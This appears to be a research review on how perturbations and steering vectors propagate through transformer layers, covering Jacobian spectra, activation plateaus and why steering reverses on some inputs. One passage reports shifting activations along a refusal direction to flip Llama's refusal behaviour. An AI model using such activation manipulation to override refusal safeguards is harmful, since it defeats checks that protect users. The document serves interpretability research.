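Since α starts at zero, the untrained network leaves every input unchanged. In a 64-layer language model trained this way, the α values grew, but the singular values of the whole stack's Jacobian stayed clustered near 1. By contrast, in an ordinary 64-layer transformer with random weights, many singular values were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

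Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found the opposite trend in GPT-2. They were studying how to tell from the weights alone whether two models share an ancestor, and wanted to know whether a pattern in trained weights arises because training pushes layers toward isometry. They measured the deviation

δ = ‖JᵀJ / ‖J‖² − I/d‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and d is the width. It is zero for any rotation, even one that also rescales every direction by the same factor. Trained Jacobians had deviations 5 to 12 times larger than those of randomly initialized models, which rules out that explanation of the pattern.

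The square of δ equals Σpᵢ² − 1/d, with pᵢ defined as for effective rank, so δ also determines 1/Σpᵢ², an alternative count of the directions that a matrix passes on strongly. The last two columns below use this conversion and are approximate.

| Model | Width | δ, random weights | δ, trained | Strong directions, random weights | Strong directions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.025 | 0.297 | 520 | 11 |
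| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.026 | 0.242 | 600 | 17 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 0.025 | 0.155 | 710 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.024 | 0.122 | 830 | 64 |

Architecture probably explains much of the disagreement. In trained ReZero models, the average size of α was 0.090 with 12 layers and 0.019 with 64, close to one divided by the number of layers. Each layer therefore changes the stream only slightly, much like in the networks for which Tarnowski and colleagues proved isometry with random weights. GPT-2 adds its layers at full strength and normalizes their inputs. Bachlechner and colleagues point out that this normalization alone is incompatible with exact isometry.

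*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) finds that the controlling quantity is the strength of a layer's contribution relative to the stream that bypasses it. In random 48-layer residual networks without attention, the effective rank fell steadily with depth when layers contributed at full strength, but was nearly preserved when each contribution was divided by the square root of the number of layers. If a layer's contribution is uncorrelated with the identity, the measurements on Llama give a rough estimate of this ratio in a trained model, which falls from about 3.6 in an early layer to 0.6 in a late one. Everett notes that many leading models, including Llama and DeepSeek, keep their layers at full strength, so GPT-2 is a better guide to them than ReZero.

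The two measures also respond to different features of a matrix. Bachlechner and colleagues plotted a histogram, in which every singular value counts equally. δ depends on the squares of the singular values, so a few large ones can dominate it. If a layer of width 768 stretched one direction 18-fold and left all the others unchanged, its δ would match that of trained GPT-2 small, but a histogram would show near-perfect isometry. The difference matters for steering because most vectors would pass through such a layer almost unchanged. Neither team applied the other's measure, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

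Losing isometry is consistent with what the theory says about trainability. In experiments with feedforward, residual and convolutional networks, *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) found that starting close to isometry on a subset of directions was enough to stabilize training, even if it wasn't preserved throughout. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Oymak and colleagues that trained MLPs and convolutional networks also often have concentrated spectra, with a few large singular values.

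The training objective affects how concentrated the Jacobian becomes. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared image models trained with different objectives. Barlow Twins, which learns features that are uncorrelated with each other, kept a high effective rank at every depth. The rank dropped sharply in the middle layers of DINOv2 and of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. In DINOv2 it briefly reached 4. A formula based only on architecture and initial weights could not predict this difference.

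### Repeating one layer

The best evidence that successful attention models operate near criticality comes from models that apply the same layer repeatedly. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, trained such models on Sudoku puzzles with 16 passes through one attention layer and computed their Lyapunov exponents under various settings. Only models with normalization and exponents near zero achieved high accuracy. Models with symmetric weights, whose updates are guaranteed to settle, had negative exponents and were less accurate. The exponents were similar in image classification and language modelling.

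The largest exponent in successful models was slightly positive, at about 0.1. A perturbation can then grow about fivefold over 16 passes, so "near-critical" is a loose description. The result is also a correlation, and normalization could improve accuracy for reasons other than its effect on the exponents. The models had no MLPs, masking or information about token positions.

Even without those differences, the finding would not apply directly to a stack of distinct layers, because repeating one layer compounds its preference for certain directions. Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, examined this effect in ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. When they left out the MLPs and simplified the normalization, all tokens converged to the leading eigenvector of the attention weights or, in some versions, to a plane spanned by two such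 directions. In GPT-2 and BERT, most layers also pulled tokens toward a leading eigenvector, but it differed from layer to layer, so the tokens never aligned strongly with any of them.

If two successive layers both apply the matrix A from the earlier example, the maximum gain for a perturbation is about 18. If the second layer instead applies the transpose of A, which has the same eigenvalues, the maximum gain is about 100. The eigenvalues of separate layers therefore don't determine the gain of a stack.

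Depth also matters. A Lyapunov exponent describes the limit of infinitely many steps. For applying A repeatedly, it is ln 0.9, or about −0.105, so every perturbation eventually dies out. But the maximum gain is still about 12 after 32 steps, and it falls to 0.03 only after 100. Ostrow and colleagues point out that a transformer has a finite number of layers, so it has only finite-time exponents, like those that Storm and colleagues mapped.

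### Do the layers line up?

Training can also break the theory's assumption of independent layers by aligning one layer's Jacobian with another's. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) tested for this in more than 30 language models, using each layer's Jacobian without the residual connection. Two layers are coupled if a push along each of one layer's strongest input directions produces a response along the same output direction in both layers.

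Coupling was low in untrained models and grew throughout training, most of all between neighbouring layers. It also appeared between different tokens in a prompt, which is mildly encouraging for transfer because a layer then responds similarly to the same change at different positions. Across models, average coupling was strongly related to benchmark scores (R² = 0.80), but better training could produce both, so this doesn't show that coupling improves a model. Only differences between coupling scores are informative, because the formula would give two unrelated Jacobians a score of about 0.68 if each had ten equal leading singular values.

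Aubry and colleagues tested whether two layers have the same input directions and the same output directions. Fernando and Guitchounts instead compared the leading output directions of one full Jacobian with the leading input directions of the next, and found that they barely overlap. The overlap was 0.016 in Llama, the value expected by chance, and 0.032 in trained OLMo. Because this is a different comparison, the low overlap does not necessarily contradict Aubry and colleagues' result.

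Both results can be true at once. Suppose that every layer takes the component of its input along a unit vector q and adds half that amount along a unit vector p. If p and q are perpendicular, the layers are perfectly coupled, but none responds to what the others add. After a unit push along q, each of 32 layers then makes the same addition, and the response along p reaches a length of 16. If the additions had independent random directions, the response would typically reach only about 2.8. If p and q were the same vector, each layer would also amplify the previous layers' additions, and the push would grow by a factor of 1.5³², or more than 400,000. When the layers' outputs don't overlap with the directions they respond to, coupling therefore makes the response grow faster than the theory assumes, but the response doesn't explode. *MSign* (2026) argues that alignment between layers' Jacobians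 amplifies exploding gradients when the training of a language model becomes unstable.

Models differ in how strongly their layers are coordinated. Without the residual connection, the overlap between one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs was 3.8 times the chance level in trained OLMo, with a peak in the middle layers, but only 1.2 times in Llama. This fits the Schur experiment, where giving the layers random axes destroyed most of the concentration in OLMo but much less of it in Llama. In OLMo, the concentration seems to depend on coordination between layers, which a theory that treats layers as independent leaves out.

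## Do residual streams amplify or damp perturbations?

Jacobians describe infinitesimal changes, and researchers usually compute them one layer at a time. Several teams have instead changed a trained model's activations by a finite amount and followed the difference through the network. Some found that the difference grows, and described language models as chaotic. Others found that the network damps it. They disagree largely because they used changes of very different sizes and measured the response in different ways.

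### Expansion inside attention and MLPs

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) makes the most detailed case for amplification. It computes separate Jacobians for attention and the MLP in each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. The layer results were qualitatively identical on a second model, Phi-4-mini.

The MLPs in this model are gated, which means that they multiply two projections of the input, neuron by neuron:

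MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The largest singular value of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 in every layer. The mean squared gain over all directions was above 1 in all but the first few layers and increased toward the end of the network.

Jaca and colleagues also derived a mean-field formula for that average:

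mean squared gain ≈ F_down × (F_up × s² + F_gate × d²)

Each F is the scaled total size of a weight matrix. The gate values multiply any change that arrives through W_up, and s² is their mean square. The corresponding multipliers for changes that arrive through W_gate have mean square d². The derivation assumes that cross-terms between neurons cancel, as they would with random weights, and that all neurons have weights of similar total size. In the trained model, the formula still tracked the exact value through all the layers. The main gap was in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the measured average.

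This is good evidence that mean-field averaging can still hold after training, at least for a single MLP. The formula uses s² and d², which come from running the model on text, so it is not the weight-only diagnostic the paper describes. Like the APJN, it gives every steering vector the same gain.

The team estimated attention's largest gain over a whole sequence, counting the response at every position. This gain was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Perturbing one token that all later positions attend to would produce such growth, because equal responses at N positions have a combined norm √N times the norm of one.

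These gains don't apply directly to the residual stream, because attention and the MLP receive normalized inputs. Suppose the stream's entries have a root mean square of 10 and the MLP doubles the length of a typical perturbation to its normalized input. Normalization shrinks a perturbation to the stream tenfold and the MLP then doubles it, so the MLP adds a response one fifth as long as the original perturbation. If that response is perpendicular to the original, adding it makes the stream's perturbation only 2% longer.

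To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues made small changes to one token's embedding and tracked the resulting difference through complete layers. Its length rose quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and fell in the last layers. In the middle layers, its length was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the initial change therefore doubled the difference to within about 1%, as the first-order theory requires.

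Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, found similar proportionality for much larger changes. Luick shortened one token's input vector in sequences of 64 random tokens repeated once. The response remained proportional to the change up to about 10% of the vector's length in Gemma-2-2B, and up to about 5% in Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. At the position where Gemma predicts the second appearance of the changed token, the response grew through the layers and rose sharply in the last two. But the change was made at a different position, so the response here starts from zero and its growth partly reflects attention carrying the change over.

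### When the perturbation is a rounding error

The largest reported gains come from changes far smaller than any steering vector. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) changed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in steps close to the smallest difference the computer can represent. Most steps changed nothing, but a few caused sudden jumps. In Llama, the median gain per step was zero, while the mean was 3.8 million on one set of prompts and 8.8 million on another.

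The jumps were small. Over a whole sweep, the model's final activation drifted by at most about 0.0001 on the first set of prompts and 0.015 on the second. If rounding shifts the output by 0.0001 after a change of 10⁻¹⁰, the apparent gain is a million, but a change a billion times larger won't shift it a billion times as far.

With changes of 10⁻¹⁰, growth was also similar in the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, those it stretches least and a random direction. With changes of 0.1, growth broadly followed the singular values. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the singular values ranged from 615 down to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the same network can greatly amplify a change or almost erase it, depending on its direction.

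*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces rounding errors mainly to the points where one operation passes its result to the next, and likewise finds that specific layers amplify them. Rounding matters for interpreting *Chaos in reason* because its experiments on generated text used changes with a total length of only 0.00025 to 0.0005. Most of the model's activation values lie between 0.5 and 1, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart. Jaca and colleagues chose changes this small because they were the smallest that still gave a linear response, but their effects are hard to distinguish from rounding noise.

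### One different token

In those text experiments, the model always chose the most probable next token. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical text. They differed only in their activations, and that difference sometimes shrank. Then the runs chose different tokens, each continued from its own text, and they quickly diverged.

Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a sign of chaos, but nearby paths separate exponentially in classical chaos, and exponential curves fitted these jumps poorly. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that generation can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues examined such a near tie on a grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ along each axis, and the winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points.

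The runs diverge only if attention preserves the difference between them until a near tie occurs. When Jaca and colleagues restricted each token to attending only to itself, the runs never diverged. They also stayed together at intermediate window lengths, because the changed prompt left the attention window before any token flipped. With long windows, the runs did diverge, after a delay.

The same model can amplify or suppress rounding differences. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* compares runs of a feedback loop around Qwen2.5-0.5B, in pairs that differed only in rounding. The two runs' most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 settings where the loop was chaotic and in 7 of 192 where it was periodic.

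Researchers usually add a steering vector at every token rather than just once. Even so, if the model always picks the most probable token, the vector can shift the logits considerably without changing the generated text. Comparing only the text would then understate how far the intervention transfers.

### Activation plateaus

Evidence for damping comes mostly from perturbations that are large relative to the activation. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activation toward random directions just before the second layer of GPT-2 small, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect on the next-token distribution with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started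 from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

A 40° rotation moves an activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 times its length, so the plateau covers large changes. But the KL divergence exaggerates how flat the plateau is. The divergence has its minimum at zero change, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the logits change in proportion to the perturbation, a perturbation one fifth as large produces only about 4% of the divergence.

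In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem by perturbing the final layer's output, just before the unembedding. The KL curve still had a step shape, even though no later layer could have produced a plateau. They therefore measured the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer instead. This distance grows linearly at first, at a rate that varies between perturbations, and then rises steeply.

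In one experiment on GPT-2 small, researchers made 1,000 perturbations, each pushing one real activation toward another. On average, the slope of the response departed from its initial value by more than 10% at a push of length 12, and the response rose most steeply at length 21. A typical activation in the perturbed layer has a length of about 56. So there is a real plateau, where the response is weaker but the first-order gain is not zero.

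### Regions that appear with training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues tested whether such plateaus come from the architecture or from training (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a blend of two prompts' activations, gradually shifted the blend from one prompt to the other, and measured how far the last layer's output moved. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and ran the main test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts.

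With random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the blend. In trained models, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped near the middle of the blend, and then changed little. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Theories that assume random weights therefore leave out the effect that matters most for large interventions.

Similar prompts produced nearly straight curves in the smallest Qwen2 model, for example when one ended in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues suggest that both prompts lie in one stable region. Alternatively, the activations of similar prompts may be closer together, and any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Similar and dissimilar pairs differed less in larger Qwen2 models.

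Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which a fixed set of neurons is active. On the way from one prompt to another, hundreds or thousands of neurons switched sign, but the output usually jumped only once. The Jacobian can therefore change many times without a large change in the output.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped regions of activation space in models of about 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They moved activations around circles, keeping the activations' length constant, and measured how much a few layers stretched each part of the circle. Stretching was low around real activations and peaked about 90° away. On a circle through two real activations, a ridge of strong stretching usually separated them. Artificial activations also lay in areas of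 low stretching, but pairs of them generally had no ridge between them. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to the MLPs, based on their own observations and earlier experiments.

A simple model explains how many mild effects can add up to a sharp edge. Let t be the position on a path between two activations, with t = 0 at one and t = 1 at the other, and suppose each layer changes it by

t′ = 3t² − 2t³

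A position of 0.3 becomes 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005 over four layers, while 0.7 moves toward 1 just as fast. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies small differences by 1.5, or about 5 over four layers. The same layers therefore damp perturbations near either activation and amplify them halfway between.

The model also implies that plateaus should be more pronounced when more layers follow the perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, cite experiments that found this, which is why they perturbed early layers and measured at late ones. Janiak and colleagues still saw a jump in Qwen2-1.5B when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1, but the curve was smoother.

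### An injected vector fades, but its effect can build up

A steering vector can also lose strength along its own direction. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can report changes to its own activations. They added concept vectors, such as one for "betrayal", to the tokens of one sentence and compared the residual stream with that of an unchanged run. The difference between the two streams along the injected vector decayed exponentially over later layers, and their cosine similarity returned toward 1.

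A rising cosine between the original and perturbed streams is weak evidence of damping, because the cosine can also rise when the stream itself grows. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the stream's length grows roughly exponentially with depth in several models. If a perturbation is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the cosine is 0.71. If the stream then grows tenfold while the perturbation stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.995.

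The decaying component is stronger evidence. In a random transformer, the residual connection would carry the vector forward and the later layers' responses would be almost unrelated to it, so the component would stay near its original value. Its decay therefore indicates that later layers actively cancel it. This resembles self-repair, in which later model components partly compensate for a changed one.

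But a response can fade along the injected direction and grow in others. In a test with five sentences, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2. At each later layer, they applied the final normalization and the unembedding to the last token's stream to try to read off which sentence the model would name. The readout was correct in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, against 20% by chance. The injected vector's effect on the answer thus developed over the same layers in which the vector was fading.

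In a test with ten sentences, injections at layer 11 or later left accuracy at chance or below. The researchers suggest that late injections fail both because the network attenuates them and because too few layers remain to carry the information to the answer. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

### Which directions leave the plateau first

A steering vector usually represents a difference between real activations, so it may behave differently from a random perturbation. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that perturbations toward another real activation left the plateau earlier than perturbations toward an artificial one. The model seemed especially sensitive to some directions in real activations.

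Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. A push from the current activation toward another one also subtracts the current activation, and that subtraction itself has a strong effect. They replaced these directions with differences between two unrelated activations and tested them at layer 6 on about 2 million tokens. Real and artificial activations then had nearly the same average effect, though both had a larger effect than uniformly random directions. According to a later note on the original post, the baseline may explain much of the first result.

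Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a more specific test based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature then creates weak false signals along other features' directions. A network that computes with such features would have to suppress these false signals while still responding to real ones. It should therefore respond more strongly to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to one of equal length split between two.

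The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. The researchers rotated the last token's activation a at layer 2 by an angle α toward a direction d:

a(α) = cos α × a + sin α × |a| × d⊥/|d⊥|

The vector d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. This norm-matched rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so differences in length can't explain the response. The response is how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taken as the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold, set for each pair of directions at half of the smaller peak response.

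Next they rotated activations toward mixtures of the two directions and fitted the exponent p in

(x₁/s₁)ᵖ + (x₂/s₂)ᵖ = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, and x₁ and x₂ are the components of a mixture at the point where it breaks the plateau. With p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, which becomes a circle when each axis is rescaled by its own sensitivity. A mixture then breaks the plateau at the same rescaled length as either direction alone. With p above 2, an even mixture needs a longer rescaled push than either direction alone.

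When p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form vᵀAv. In d dimensions, the matrix A has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't make many more than d feature directions all more sensitive than their mixtures. A linear response has the same limitation because its squared length is also a quadratic form, vᵀJᵀJv. If the two directions produce perpendicular responses, a first-order theory predicts p = 2 on any single input, so a consistently higher value suggests nonlinearity.

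| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, from prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a few active features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO, a search for directions with the largest downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
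| Principal components, along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Differences between randomly paired activations are the strictest control, because they resemble contrastive directions in everything except a shared concept. Contrastive directions also gave mean values of p between 2.24 and 2.63 across all six models and in tests with other layers, response measures and additive pushes. Rotating contrastive directions toward random ones steadily lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.

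The advantage is consistent but small. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either direction alone. At p = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, the push is about 5% longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that true feature directions may have higher exponents. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones.

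They also caution that a high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, and that plateaus may reflect general robustness instead of error correction. The median over texts also hides variation between inputs. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma, the response exceeded that for a random direction on at least 63% of texts at every angle, so up to 37% of texts could be exceptions at a given angle. The overall size of the response also varied substantially from text to text.

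### How far the findings fit together

Differences in perturbation size explain much of the conflict. The percentages below give each perturbation's size relative to the length of the activation it changed or, for the experiments of Giglemiani and colleagues, relative to the typical activation length of 56.

| Study | Place and direction of the push | Relative size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luick | Input of Gemma-2-2B, along the token's own vector | Up to 10% | Proportional to the push |
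| Giglemiani and colleagues | Second layer of GPT-2 small, toward another real activation | 22% | Slope has changed by a tenth |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | Same | 37% | Rises most steeply |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Second layer of GPT-2 small, toward random directions | 68% | KL divergence begins to climb |

A response can therefore be linear for small pushes and jump for large ones. The gain on a plateau can also be above 1. For example, if the gain is 2 near an activation and 10 at the edge of its region, the response curve has a plateau even though the network doubles every small push. Jaca and colleagues used only very small changes, so the growth they measured is compatible with plateaus.

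A perturbation's direction matters because a steering vector built from activations may lie partly within the few effective dimensions that Fernando and Guitchounts found. Its distance from the measured layer also matters. A perturbation added shortly before the output leaves few layers in which plateaus can form, while one added near the input can change direction several times before it reaches the measured layer.

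Results still conflict on what happens in the last layers. The absolute length of a perturbation fell there in the reasoning model, but rose sharply in the last two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Both teams measured absolute length, so growth of the residual stream can't explain the difference. They used different models, directions and token positions, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

The evidence on Gemma also conflicts. Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in several model families but name Gemma as a notable exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they rotated activations at constant length instead of blending two activations. The evidence on artificial activations conflicts too. They had weak plateaus or none in GPT-2 small, but Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial activations lie in areas of low stretching, much like real ones.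 That study followed them through only a few layers at a time, which might explain the difference.

### Fixed strength, variable edge

An experimenter could choose one strength just beyond the edge of a plateau if that edge varied little between inputs. Giglemiani and colleagues found the steepest rise at an average push of 20.6, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If these positions follow a normal distribution, a push of 20.6 crosses the edge in half of the cases, and crossing it in 95% of cases takes a push of 29. That is at least 2.4 times the push needed in the 5% of cases with the nearest edges. These figures probably overstate the variation for a single steering vector, because the perturbations differed in target as well as starting point.

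Average results are also misleading when inputs reach their edges at different strengths. Suppose each input's output barely changes before its edge and changes completely after it. As the strength increases, more inputs cross their edges, so the average effect rises smoothly. When the average is half its maximum, almost no input shows half the effect. The slope of the average, a common score for steerability, then depends mainly on how many inputs cross per unit of strength.

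Finlayson and colleagues tested whether adapting the steering strength to each input helps. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found separate regions for refusing and complying along the refusal direction, and moving a single token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. To steer from English to Chinese, they chose a strength for each input that placed its activation in the region for Chinese. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. If the total token count stayed the same, the Chinese share rose only from about 83% to 86%. Adapting the strength can correct for differences in distance to the region's edge, but it can't help when the vector leads toward the wrong region.

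## Why does a steering vector work on some inputs and reverse on others?

The effect of a steering vector varies widely between inputs and often reverses, even when the test prompts come from the same dataset as the prompts used to build the vector.

### How often steering reverses

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions written by a language model, each about one behaviour, such as willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they built a vector by Contrastive Activation Addition and added it at the last token of new questions. They measured m, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They ran each question with the vector at seven strengths between −1.5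 and 1.5 and calculated the question's steerability, the slope of m against strength, which is negative if the vector steers away from the behaviour.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some questions with negative steerability. In several datasets, almost half the questions did. The distribution usually had a single peak in datasets where steering worked well, but questions often formed two clusters where it worked poorly, and in some cases one of the clusters lay below zero.

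Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. They counted a question as reversed if adding the vector at strength 1 lowered m. About a third of all questions reversed, and the rate for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. If the effects within a dataset were normally distributed, a reversal rate of one third would mean their standard deviation was about 2.3 times their mean.

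Reversals also occurred on the datasets where steering worked best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports an average shift of 2.1 to 3.2 logits on the six most steerable datasets, depending on the format of the training prompts. Steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions in those datasets.

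### The role of the answer letters

One cause is the format of the answers. Each question labels its two answers A and B, and in some datasets the answers are Yes and No. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter and which word represented the target behaviour, so the averaged vector should not be biased towards either. But steerability often depended heavily on the letter or word of the target answer. The bias varied by dataset, towards B for questions about accepting a neutral change of goals and towards A for one set of questions about self-awareness. In some datasets, the letter and word explained much of the variance in steerability between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

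The first-order formula shows why the format matters so much. Let r(x) be the amount by which the vector raises the logit of A relative to B on question x. The effect on behaviour is r(x) when A is the target answer and −r(x) when B is. A vector that transfers perfectly must therefore raise A's logit relative to B's on half the questions and lower it on the other half.

Suppose the vector adds an amount a toward whichever answer shows the behaviour, and an amount b toward the letter A whether or not A shows it. The effect is a + b when A is the target answer and a − b when B is. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the effects are 2.5 and −0.5. Their average of 1 looks like success, although the effect reverses on half the questions. This letter bias would also produce two clusters like those Tan and colleagues observed.

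In the earlier calculations, high response overlap made transfer likely because the readout w was the same for all inputs, but here w changes sign with the order of the answers. If the response J(x)v were identical on every question, the vector would favour the same letter everywhere and reverse on half of a balanced dataset. The vector can steer well in this format only if the later layers combine it with information about which letter stands for which answer. The datasets with few reversals suggest that trained models can do this. A reversal on a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence that the response is erratic, because a stable response would also cause reversals.

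### Resistant inputs or mismatched vectors?

Some inputs might resist every steering vector, for instance because the later layers damp all perturbations on them. Comparing different vectors for the same behaviour gives some evidence on whether such inputs exist.

Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of training prompt, which combined up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors from every type shifted the average in the right direction, and no type clearly outperformed the others. But the vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

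Braun then compared where these vectors worked. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and vectors built from the five worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. So different vectors tend to work on the same behaviours but not on the same questions.

The mixed correlations suggest that the effect depends on the angle between the vector and each input's gradient, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If an input's gain alone determined the effect, the same questions would respond strongly to every vector. Letter biases that differ between the vectors could also produce part of this pattern.

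Tan and colleagues instead changed the test prompts, applying vectors built from plain prompts to prompts with an added instruction, such as a statement that humans are watching the model. The ranking of datasets by steerability stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but steering was weaker on average.

They also compared each transferred vector with one built in the new setting. The transferred vector did relatively better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the gap in behaviour and relative steerability. The negative sign fits the overlap formula, in which more similar inputs have more similar responses. The relationship is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

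### Agreement and separation in the training data

Two properties of the training activations predict which behaviours steer well. Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the average cosine between the final vector and the activation difference for each training question. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. The same was true of datasets whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering direction, as measured by

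d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along that direction. Both measures describe how the model represents a behaviour at the layer of intervention. They contain no information about the later layers, and each gives one number per dataset.

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering becomes unreliable when a behaviour has no single coherent direction. In the thesis, training prompts with an instruction and no answer filled in gave such consistent differences that a vector built from ten pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. But these vectors did not steer more reliably than the others. A likely reason is that every pair contains the same two instructions, which add a common component to all the differences whatever the question. High agreement among the differences can identify a promising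 dataset, but changing the prompts to increase it doesn't necessarily improve the vector.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that separation had no predictive value. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, and had another language model score the answers. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045.

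The two results are compatible because the measures differ. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between positive and negative examples, which they describe in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. Braun and colleagues used d′, which divides the distance by the spread. Two groups 10 units apart have a d′ of 5 if their standard deviation is 2 but 0.5 if it is 20, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether a vector will work.

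### Whether the vector points toward the answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) looks at the output layer instead. Like Hahami and colleagues, Billa uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an earlier layer's activations. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the top token under the logit lens.

Billa tested this measure on 24 concept families, each with two single-word answers, such as "metal" and "wood", and the same number of prompts for both. The steering effect was the increase in the target token's probability. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The uniform design mattered, because across more varied tasks the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

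These correlations are high partly because some concepts have almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 concepts.

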